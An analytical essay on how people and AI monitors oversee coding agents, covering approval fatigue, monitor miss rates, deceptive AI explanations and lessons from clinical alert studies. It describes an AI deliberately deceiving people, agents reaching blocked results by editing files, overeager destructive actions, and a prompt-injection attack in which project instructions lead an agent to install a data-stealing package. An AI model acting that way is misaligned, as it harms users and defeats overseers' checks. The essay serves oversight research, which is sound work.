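In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing than Honest AI Systems*, Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 participants to judge whether news headlines were true, with help from an AI that sometimes classified headlines wrongly. The AI's deceptive explanations were more persuasive than its honest ones. They also strengthened belief in false headlines, and weakened belief in true ones, more than a wrong classification without an explanation did. Neither a habit of careful thinking nor low trust in AI reliably protected people.

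More encouragingly, people found deceptive explanations less credible when the reasoning didn't support the conclusion, so they noticed at least some bad logic. They had much more trouble with valid arguments based on false premises. The experiment is an extreme case, because the researchers had the AI deceive people on purpose and a monitor will usually be wrong by accident. But Si and colleagues' fact-checking study found that people also relied too much on mistaken explanations that nobody had designed to mislead.

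A good argument should reassure an approver only to the extent that such arguments accompany right verdicts more often than wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of 100,000 proposed actions are unsafe, and that a monitor clears 98% of the safe actions and 20% of the unsafe ones. It clears 97,220 actions, of which 200 are unsafe, so the verdict alone reduces the chance that a cleared action is unsafe from 1% to 0.21%.

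Suppose the monitor's rationale is convincing for 95% of the actions it rightly clears and 90% of those it wrongly clears. Among actions with a convincing rationale, 0.19% are unsafe, so the approver has learned almost nothing beyond the verdict from the quality of the argument. The approver can learn much more by checking a fact that is true of every safe action but only a quarter of the wrongly cleared ones. The unsafe share among actions that pass this check falls to 0.05%.

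The reduction from 1% to 0.21% also assumes that the monitor's verdict gives the approver new information. If the agent has already said that the branches are merged, and the monitor clears the deletion based on that claim, its agreement tells the approver nothing new. An approver who counts it as a second opinion will be too confident. To avoid this, the prompt would have to show which statements came from the agent and which the monitor had checked itself.

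An approver can use a good argument to decide what to check. If its facts are true and they settle the question, the approver can rely on it no matter who wrote it or why. But the approver can't tell from the quality of the writing whether the facts are true, whether the monitor looked at them, or whether it left out anything important. In this example, a bad argument is more informative than a good one. Of the 4,871 cleared actions with an unconvincing rationale, 20 are unsafe, or about 0.41%. That is twice the rate for cleared actions as a whole, which would justify a closer look at the command.

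## Approval fatigue in agent permission prompts

In most of the experiments described so far, judging the AI's output was the participants' main task. A developer using a coding agent may instead face hundreds of approval prompts in the middle of other work, nearly all of them harmless. Scrutiny tends to decline as such prompts repeat, which is known as approval fatigue. If it declines far enough, a verdict, rationale or evidence in the prompt can do little to help or mislead the developer.

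### Habituation to warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a response as a stimulus repeats. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used brain imaging to study it in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply after the second exposure to a security warning, and fell further after that.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, tested whether behaviour changes too. For three weeks, 102 students installed apps on their own phones from a store the researchers had built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app wanted. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they were supposed to refuse, such as one to delete their photos. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, yet the share of risky apps they refused fell from 87% to 64%.

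These students knew what to look for, and at the end they still rated the four permissions as very worrying. The most likely explanation is that they had stopped reading the warnings. About half of them saw a warning that always looked the same but listed different permissions for each app, much as a monitor's rationale would change from prompt to prompt. The others saw warnings whose appearance kept changing, and their refusal rate fell more slowly. In an online experiment by Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013), only 14% of people immediately noticed when the text of a familiar dialog changed. Changing the text of a familiar prompt may therefore not be enough to make an approver read it.

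Habituation also spreads from one kind of message to another. In the online experiment in *The Fog of Warnings*, people who had got used to a frequent notification unrelated to security paid less attention to a one-time security warning and were less likely to heed it. If agents' prompts have the same effect, people could ignore a monitor's first serious warning because they had got used to harmless prompts.

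### A dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest test of this problem with a coding agent is the Anthropic trial mentioned earlier, which planted one clearly dangerous command in each session. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. The vendor recorded whether each tester approved the planted command, which never ran.

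The testers denied 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's monitor blocked 937 (89%). The monitor blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers denied only six that the monitor allowed. Stopping every command that either the testers or the monitor rejected would have caught 943 (89.6%), barely more than the monitor caught alone. Testers denied about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's block rate stayed flat.

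Repetition within a session explains only part of the testers' poor performance, because about 83% of them approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Some may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts in their ordinary work. Others may have felt they had little to protect, since the test environment contained none of their own projects. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 82% of practitioners were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. People might be more careful with their own code, although knowing about the evaluation should have made the testers more careful too.

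The decline from 17% to 5% is also a comparison between different testers, because each one saw only one planted command. Perhaps the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic does not report how it chose the position of the command or how many testers saw it early and late.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers denied safe commands, so the results can't show whether they became worse at recognising danger or just readier to approve. If they wrongly denied 3% of safe commands early in a session and 0.5% later, their ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones (d′) would have stayed at about 0.93, and only their threshold for denial would have risen. A higher threshold would be a reasonable response to 50 harmless prompts in a row. The remedy depends on which change occurred, because a warning might be enough to lower the threshold again,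 but people who have stopped reading the prompts need a reason to start reading them again.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used the results to justify making the monitor the default. The test also used clearly dangerous commands, which favored a monitor designed to block them. The most important limitation for judging the effect of rationales is that no tester saw the monitor's verdict or reasons. A short note giving them might have led testers to read the command and catch far more than 13.6%. If testers had just obeyed the note, they would have caught 89%, but the company could then have left the decision to the monitor.

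### Approval rates in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but according to Anthropic they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. An earlier Anthropic article put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. A high approval rate does not by itself show inattention, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if 99% were safe.

The contrast with plans is more informative because it shows that the same users sometimes push back on an agent. But users may often reject a plan because they want a different approach, and the rejections don't show that they would spot a dangerous step. Plans are also easier to read. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, observe that products offer their most informative displays for plans and file edits, while most approval prompts show a raw command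 on one line.

Many users avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered any program written in Python or another language, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. 62% had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The reason may often be impatience. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) questioned 16 people who use agents. Of these, 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully.

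Experienced users may also supervise agents differently. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic analysis, which found that new users let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That may be a better use of attention when work can be undone, but an interruption can come too late to prevent a deletion.

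Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Unlike the testers, these users were working on their own projects. However, people who choose manual approval may do riskier work, and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions.

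### What the monitor misses

The monitor's miss rate depends heavily on what it has to judge. Anthropic's earlier evaluation used real overeager actions and synthetic attempts to leak data. Later, the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked the monitor with synthetic examples, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the monitor on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not.

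| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Commands planted in the tester trial | 11% |
| Real overeager actions | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, after Anthropic strengthened the monitor | 7% |
| Ambiguous requests, only actions the monitor examined | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | 81.0% |

The last two figures differ because Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project without the monitor checking the edits. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. The monitor also blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it checked in this test, compared with 0.4% of 10,000 real actions in Anthropic's evaluation. Ji and colleagues say their miss rate differs from Anthropic's because the tasks were different. Their test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the monitor more information, such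 as whether a deletion would discard unsaved work.

The 17% figure rests on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected some of the 52 from sessions in which an employee had denied the action, so people had caught some of these cases themselves.

The monitor's quick first pass let through only 6.6% of the overeager actions. The step-by-step second review cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also cleared some overeager actions that the first pass had flagged, bringing the total missed to 17%. More than half of the misses therefore came with written reasoning for a wrong verdict. A user who read that reasoning might well notice where the monitor had mistaken something for consent, but in auto mode users are never prompted about actions the monitor clears.

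In a separate evaluation, the company Trajectory Labs tested attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the agents' own resistance explains most of the result.

Of these tests, only the tester trial measured people on the same actions. Nobody knows whether approvers would beat the monitor on ambiguous requests, where knowing their own intentions should help most. Anthropic wrote in its earlier article that switching to the monitor is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

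### Letting the monitor filter the prompts

If harmless prompts wear approvers down, a monitor could clear the safe actions and ask the person only about the rest, as VS Code's Assisted permissions do. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the error rates in Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the monitor would flag about eight of the dangerous actions and 40 of the safe ones. The approver would then see 48 prompts instead of 10,000, and about 17% of them would involve dangerous actions, up from 0.1%. But five out of six prompts would still be false alarms, and frequent false alarms lead clinicians to override alerts.

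Filtering also moves the decision from the monitor to the person. If the monitor in the tester trial had sent the 937 commands it would have blocked to fresh testers, and they had denied 17% of them, the testers would have stopped about 159, or 15% of all the planted commands. The monitor would have stopped 89% by itself. Removing harmless prompts is therefore not enough unless the remaining prompts also make people more suspicious.

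In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants without a professional software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's private messages, went beyond those tasks.

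One group of 34 people approved or denied all 18 actions. A second group of 44 decided on only ten, including all seven excess actions, because a language model had already approved the other eight, all of which were necessary. The second group's instructions said the assistant would ask only when it was unsure whether an action matched the request. Both groups read the same neutral descriptions of the actions, without a recommendation or a reason for asking.

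| Excess action | Approved when people judged all 18 | Approved when the model escalated ten |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 20.6% | 29.5% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% |
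| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% |

People approved a slightly larger share of excess actions when the model escalated only some actions to them than when they judged every action. Escalation should have warned them, since 70% of escalated prompts were for excess actions, compared with 39% when people judged everything. Yan does not report a direct test of the difference in approvals. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent gives a 95% interval from about 3 percentage points lower with escalation to 14 points higher. The true interval is wider because each person made seven of these decisions. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result is hard to reconcile with escalation acting as a strong warning.

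People didn't obviously rush the escalated prompts either. They spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 seconds when they had to judge every action, although the escalated actions were probably harder to decide on. People may have understood an escalation as a question about their preferences. The instructions had said that the assistant was unsure, which is a much weaker message than "risky". Participants may also have wanted the travel insurance, in which case approving it was no mistake.

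The study can't show how well filtering protects against fatigue, because 18 prompts in a couple of minutes are too few to tire anyone. Its filter also had perfect recall, whereas a real monitor would let some excess actions through without asking. No group saw a rationale, so the study can't show whether "You did not ask for this purchase" would have made people more suspicious than a neutral prompt did.

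The 35 people in Yan's third group set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and mostly chose to have the assistant ask them each time. They also saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average, but approved an even higher share of the excess actions they were asked about, 66.8%. This comparison is less reliable because their rules determined which prompts they saw and some of them joined after random assignment had ended. All three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much protection people have.

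*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) more directly models the case for filtering, using a simulated reviewer who tires as prompts accumulate. In the simulation, more review helped up to a point and then became counterproductive. But the simulation used 125 coding-agent actions and language models as reviewers. Finding that point for human approvers would require a study of people over long sessions.

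### What developers say about the prompts

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

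These are self-reports, and the tester trial suggests that people may overestimate how careful they are. Still, their attention seems to be selective, since 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. A monitor's note might therefore get more attention if it began with the unexpected part of an action, such as "This deletes branches on the shared server".

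A long rationale would probably fare worse. In the same survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skim or skip the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee felt that following the reasoning closely turned a person from a user of AI into its maintainer. A monitor's rationale is different from the agent's reasoning, but people have the same few seconds to read both.

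Even people who read permission prompts carefully may learn little from them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including confirmed harm, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused damage. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. The reports show how prompts fail but not how often, because people tend to publish failures and not the times a prompt worked.

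In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. The prompt showed a long line of chained shell commands and included an option to turn off future prompts for the command that edits files in place. In another, the prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so an approver could read the whole prompt and still not know what they were allowing.

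The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but describes an attack that a monitor might also miss. A project's instructions tell the agent to fetch model files with a named package before running the tests, and the package secretly sends the user's data elsewhere. The command looks like an ordinary setup step to the approver, and Anthropic's monitor, which doesn't read tool output, would also have little evidence of the problem. A rationale based only on the command could only reassure the approver. To warn them, the monitor would have to check what the package does.

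## What clinical alerts show about repeated advice with reasons

Coding agents are too new for anyone to have studied their approvers over many years, but hospitals have long records of people doing a similar job. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software checks the order and may object, often with a reason, and the doctor decides whether to go ahead. Clinicians dismiss most of these objections, yet in experiments they also follow computer advice that is wrong. Both habits matter for approval prompts, because people need to heed a monitor's correct warnings and disregard its mistaken ones.

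### How a prescribing alert works

Suppose a doctor orders an antibiotic for a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The prescribing software compares the order with the patient's record, including other drugs, allergies and kidney function. If the order matches a rule for a known hazard, an alert interrupts the doctor.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, built a simulated system with typical alerts. Each alert gave a general warning about the type of error, followed by the details. Users could remove the drug, or prescribe it anyway by giving a reason for overriding the alert. They could also check the alert's information against a standard drug reference, which was available from the alert.

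An alert is much like a monitor's "deny" with a short rationale, and overriding it is like approving the action despite the objection. When no alert appears, the doctor may take that as an "allow", although the software may have no rule for the danger involved.

### Clinicians override most alerts, often with good reason

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. A well-known 2006 review had found nearly the same range, 49% to 96%.

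A high override rate could mean that clinicians aren't reading the alerts or that the alerts are poor. To find out which, researchers review patients' charts and judge each override against guidelines. In the studies that Poly and colleagues covered, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Overrides of allergy alerts were usually appropriate (63.4% to 100%), but for drug interaction alerts the range was 0% to 95%.

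A range that wide probably reflects the raters' standards as well as the clinicians' behaviour. Two of the studies covered intensive care units over overlapping months in 2016. Raters judged none of the interaction alert overrides appropriate in one study and 82% appropriate in the other. Raters within a study agreed closely, but the criteria differed between studies.

Clinical alerts are often wrong or irrelevant. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers examined 382 medication alerts and found 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often override, so the percentage for all alerts would be higher. Still, a doctor who dismissed every alert in that sample unread would have been right about 93% of the time.

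Clinicians' most common reasons for overriding alerts were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A clinician may know about past tolerance when the software does not, just as a developer may know which branches they meant to delete. A doctor who monitors a patient can stop the drug if side effects appear, but nobody can usefully monitor a deletion after approving it.

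People may not act on advice even when the reason for it is clear. Poly and colleagues recommend explaining the rationale for alerts more clearly, and they cite vague content as one cause of overrides. But their review compares override rates across hospitals and types of alert, so it can't show how much a better explanation would help.

### Repetition matters more than workload

Researchers use "alert fatigue" for at least two processes. Clinicians may be overloaded, with too many alerts and too little time to pick out the useful ones. They may also become desensitised, responding less to an alert the longer they have been receiving it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both ideas on three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians near New York. The records contained about 1.27 million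 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept alerts, but each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% fall in the acceptance rate, for example from 20% to 14%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

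Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so the rate had little room to fall. Almost a third of these alerts were repeats. If a clinician had overridden an alert once, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for that patient. This is reasonable if nothing about the patient has changed. Similarly, if a monitor objected to every command touching a shared server, an approver who had overruled it once would probably keep doing so, even when a command did something different.

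Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found no sign that clinicians became desensitised to them. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, and the season is the more likely explanation. This seems to conflict with the phone experiment in which students refused fewer risky apps over three weeks. But six reminders are very few, and the clinicians may already have been desensitised by the thousands of alerts they received each year. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to a new alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

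The study was observational, and the researchers did not judge whether individual overrides were correct. Clinicians who get more reminders may also have more complicated patients. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit the overload account.

### Fewer alerts and graded alerts

Hospitals may be able to lower override rates by removing useless alerts, but the rates can remain high. In one before-and-after study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts.

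Hospitals can also grade alerts by severity, so that only the worst ones block the order and minor ones appear without interrupting. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same drug interaction rules. Clinicians accepted 29% of interruptive alerts at the hospital that graded them and 10% at the one that did not. For the most severe alerts, the rates were 100% and 34%, but clinicians at the first hospital could not override those alerts, so the 100% reflects the block rather than better attention.

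Blocks can also do harm. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of a nearly unavoidable alert against prescribing warfarin with a particular antibiotic. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

The 2026 review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that grading alerts, requiring reasons for overrides and using machine learning to suppress unhelpful alerts have all proved feasible, but only in single-site studies.

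### When clinicians follow wrong advice

Clinicians can trust a computer too much, even though they override nine alerts in ten. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 studies, mostly from healthcare, and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26% in relative terms. If unaided clinicians got 40% of such cases wrong, those given wrong advice would get about 50% wrong.

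In *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), Lyell and Coiera found automation bias mainly in diagnosis and other tasks where checking the advice is hard. This fits the view that people over-rely on advice to save effort. They also warned that few studies tested whether people with automated advice did significantly worse than a control group.

In a prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe drugs for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's drug list contained one drug that would harm the patient. In some scenarios the alerts were correct, in others there were none, and in the rest the software missed the harmful drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one.

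| Software | Harmful drug prescribed | Safe drug wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students followed almost two thirds of the false alarms, although the researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference. They also missed many more harmful drugs when the software gave no alert than when they knew it was switched off, apparently because they took the lack of an alert to mean that the drugs were safe.

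Interruptions and longer patient descriptions made no significant difference, which doesn't fit well with the idea that bias grows with the difficulty of checking. Perhaps looking up a drug took about the same effort in every scenario. All the alerts gave details of the hazard, so the experiment can't show whether a warning without those details would have misled fewer students.

Qualified doctors make these mistakes too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The wrong suggestions did not cause all of these errors, because unaided readers would also have misjudged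 some of the same mammograms. *Black Box Warning* cites evidence that clinicians reading heart tracings accepted a false automated reading of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and that patients received unnecessary drugs in 10%.

### Explanations from a biased model

In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is wrong. They showed chest X-rays and descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

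Each participant judged two patients without AI, then six with it. A reasonably accurate model made the predictions for three of the six, and a deliberately biased model made them for the other three. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the participants saw only the predictions, and the other half also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model.

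Without AI, participants were 73.0% accurate.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Bad predictions hurt clinicians' performance much more than good predictions helped it. The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 percentage points that clinicians lost with the biased model, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the heatmaps helped, but it can't rule out a useful benefit. There is also no sign that they made clinicians more gullible.

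The result is discouraging because the heatmaps contained evidence of the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows that the biased pneumonia model highlighted features of age such as low bone density, well outside the lungs. In Jabbour's view, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. Nearly 67% of participants did not know that models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive, and the researchers suggested that descriptions in words might work better than images. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Rohan Khera and colleagues expected the time pressure of real practice to make such errors worse.

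A heatmap is also a poor stand-in for a monitor's stated reasons, because it contains no claim that a doctor could check against the patient's history.

### Language models that show their reasoning

Newer trials test written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases. One group worked alone. The other three each saw a different type of output from OpenAI's GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

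Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

Their figures on wrong advice don't support that conclusion very well. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time when shown the reasoning and 30.6% when shown only the diagnosis. Reasoning looked protective only compared with the list of five, whose top answer they followed in 80% of such cases. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason also raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, one more case out of 20. One analysis that adjusted for the model's mistakes still favoured the reasoning, but another, limited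 to cases where all three versions of the advice were equally right or wrong, found no significant benefit. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than every group of radiologists.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), the advice came with evidence instead of an argument. The researchers asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. After each answer, the physician saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own. Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

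Chanda and colleagues also used the two reliance measures introduced earlier and split the results by whether the physician thought at least one passage supported the model's answer.

| | Passage seemed to support the model | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the model's correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept own correct answer when the model was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

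Trusting passages that seemed supportive was sensible on average. When most of the physicians who rated a question saw support, the model was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. When the model was wrong despite apparent support, the passage was about the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer. A monitor's evidence could mislead an approver in the same way. A log entry showing that someone merged a branch last year is genuine and relevant, but it does not prove that nobody has added work to the branch since.

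The difference between 34.8% and 92.0% is too large to plausibly be chance, even with only 48 decisions, but its cause is less certain. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have been more inclined to think the passages supported it. The study also had no group without citations.

Training physicians to use AI does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six imaginary patients, and about 70% did. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free advice. The trial had no group without advice, so some of the gap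 could reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a remedy with 72 physicians, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 but received wrong advice for three of six patients. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy score and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the judgements of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light gave no reasons, so second opinions can evidently help without them. The published summary doesn't report separate results for right and wrong advice, so it is unclear whether physicians examined the flagged recommendations more closely or just followed the lights.

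All of these trials used written cases, and behaviour in clinics may differ. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 randomised trial with real patients, found no detectable difference in doctors' notes and decisions when a chatbot had prepared the consultation. This is evidence that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments, although the trial did not plant errors to test whether doctors would catch them.

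### Why the same people do both

Precision, the share of a system's warnings or answers that are right, explains much of the contrast. Only 7.3% of the medication alerts in the reviewed sample were relevant, while GPT-4 gave radiologists the right diagnosis in at least 75% of cases when it offered a single answer. A clinician who had learned to do whatever is usually right would dismiss nearly all the alerts and accept nearly all the diagnoses. Ancker and colleagues mention a similar idea, that people match how often they respond to a signal to how often responding helps. This habit works well on average but fails when one of the rare valid alerts appears or a diagnosis is wrong.

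Timing adds to the difference. An alert usually arrives after the doctor has decided on a drug and wants to move on. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another reason. Diagnostic advice, by contrast, answers the question the doctor is working on.

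Expertise makes both suggestions and drug alerts easier to reject. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than novices did. In Ancker's records, physicians accepted 0.2% of drug alerts and nurse practitioners accepted 0.9%. The researchers thought physicians' longer training in pharmacology might partly explain the difference, but they could not tell which group was right more often.

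The last difference is in the consequences of each choice. A busy doctor who heeds an alert has to spend time finding another drug, while a wrong override harms the patient, and only rarely. In the experiment with students, withholding a safe drug hurt nobody, and the students had to give a reason to override the alert. That may be why they obeyed false alarms that a working doctor would have dismissed.

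### What carries over to approval prompts

These differences suggest that approvers will treat a monitor's warnings and clearances differently. When dangerous actions are rare, most warnings may be false alarms, as in the earlier filtering example. Approvers may learn to dismiss them as they would prescribing alerts, whatever the stated reasons. Clearances would almost always be right, so approvers would have good reason to trust them. A rationale for "allow" is then closer to a convincing diagnosis, and the few mistaken clearances could do the kind of harm that silent software did to the students.

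People in both settings face repeated advice and interruptions, and denials also fell late in the sessions of Anthropic's trial. Based on the hospital evidence, the number of harmless objections, especially repeated ones, may matter more than how busy people are.

Clinical alerts also differ from an AI monitor's reasons in other ways. A prescribing alert challenges the doctor's own decision, whereas an approver judges an action the agent chose, which may be easier to refuse. Doctors are trained to understand the drugs they prescribe, while many approvers know what they wanted but not what a long command will do. Most alerts use standard wording that clinicians come to recognise, but a language model writes a new rationale each time and can tailor a mistaken one to the specific case.

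Hospital override rates are a poor guide to how many of an AI monitor's warnings an approver could safely ignore. A doctor who overrides an alert can order blood tests and change the dose next week, and a pharmacist or nurse may still catch any error. An agent carries out an approved command within seconds, often with nobody else checking it.

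## Changing the order and effort of the decision

Doctors see a prescribing alert after they have chosen a drug, but approvers usually see a monitor's note before they have decided, so the note can shape their view of the action from the start. A designer could show the note after the approver has decided, or make the approver do some thinking before they can click "allow", without changing what the monitor writes.

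Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. They interrupt people at the moment of decision so that a quick impression isn't enough to decide. Doctors use some, such as checklists and "time-outs" for reconsidering a diagnosis.

### Delaying the AI's advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing on 199 people. The participants looked at pictures of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps and estimated the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

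Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others got one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
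| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

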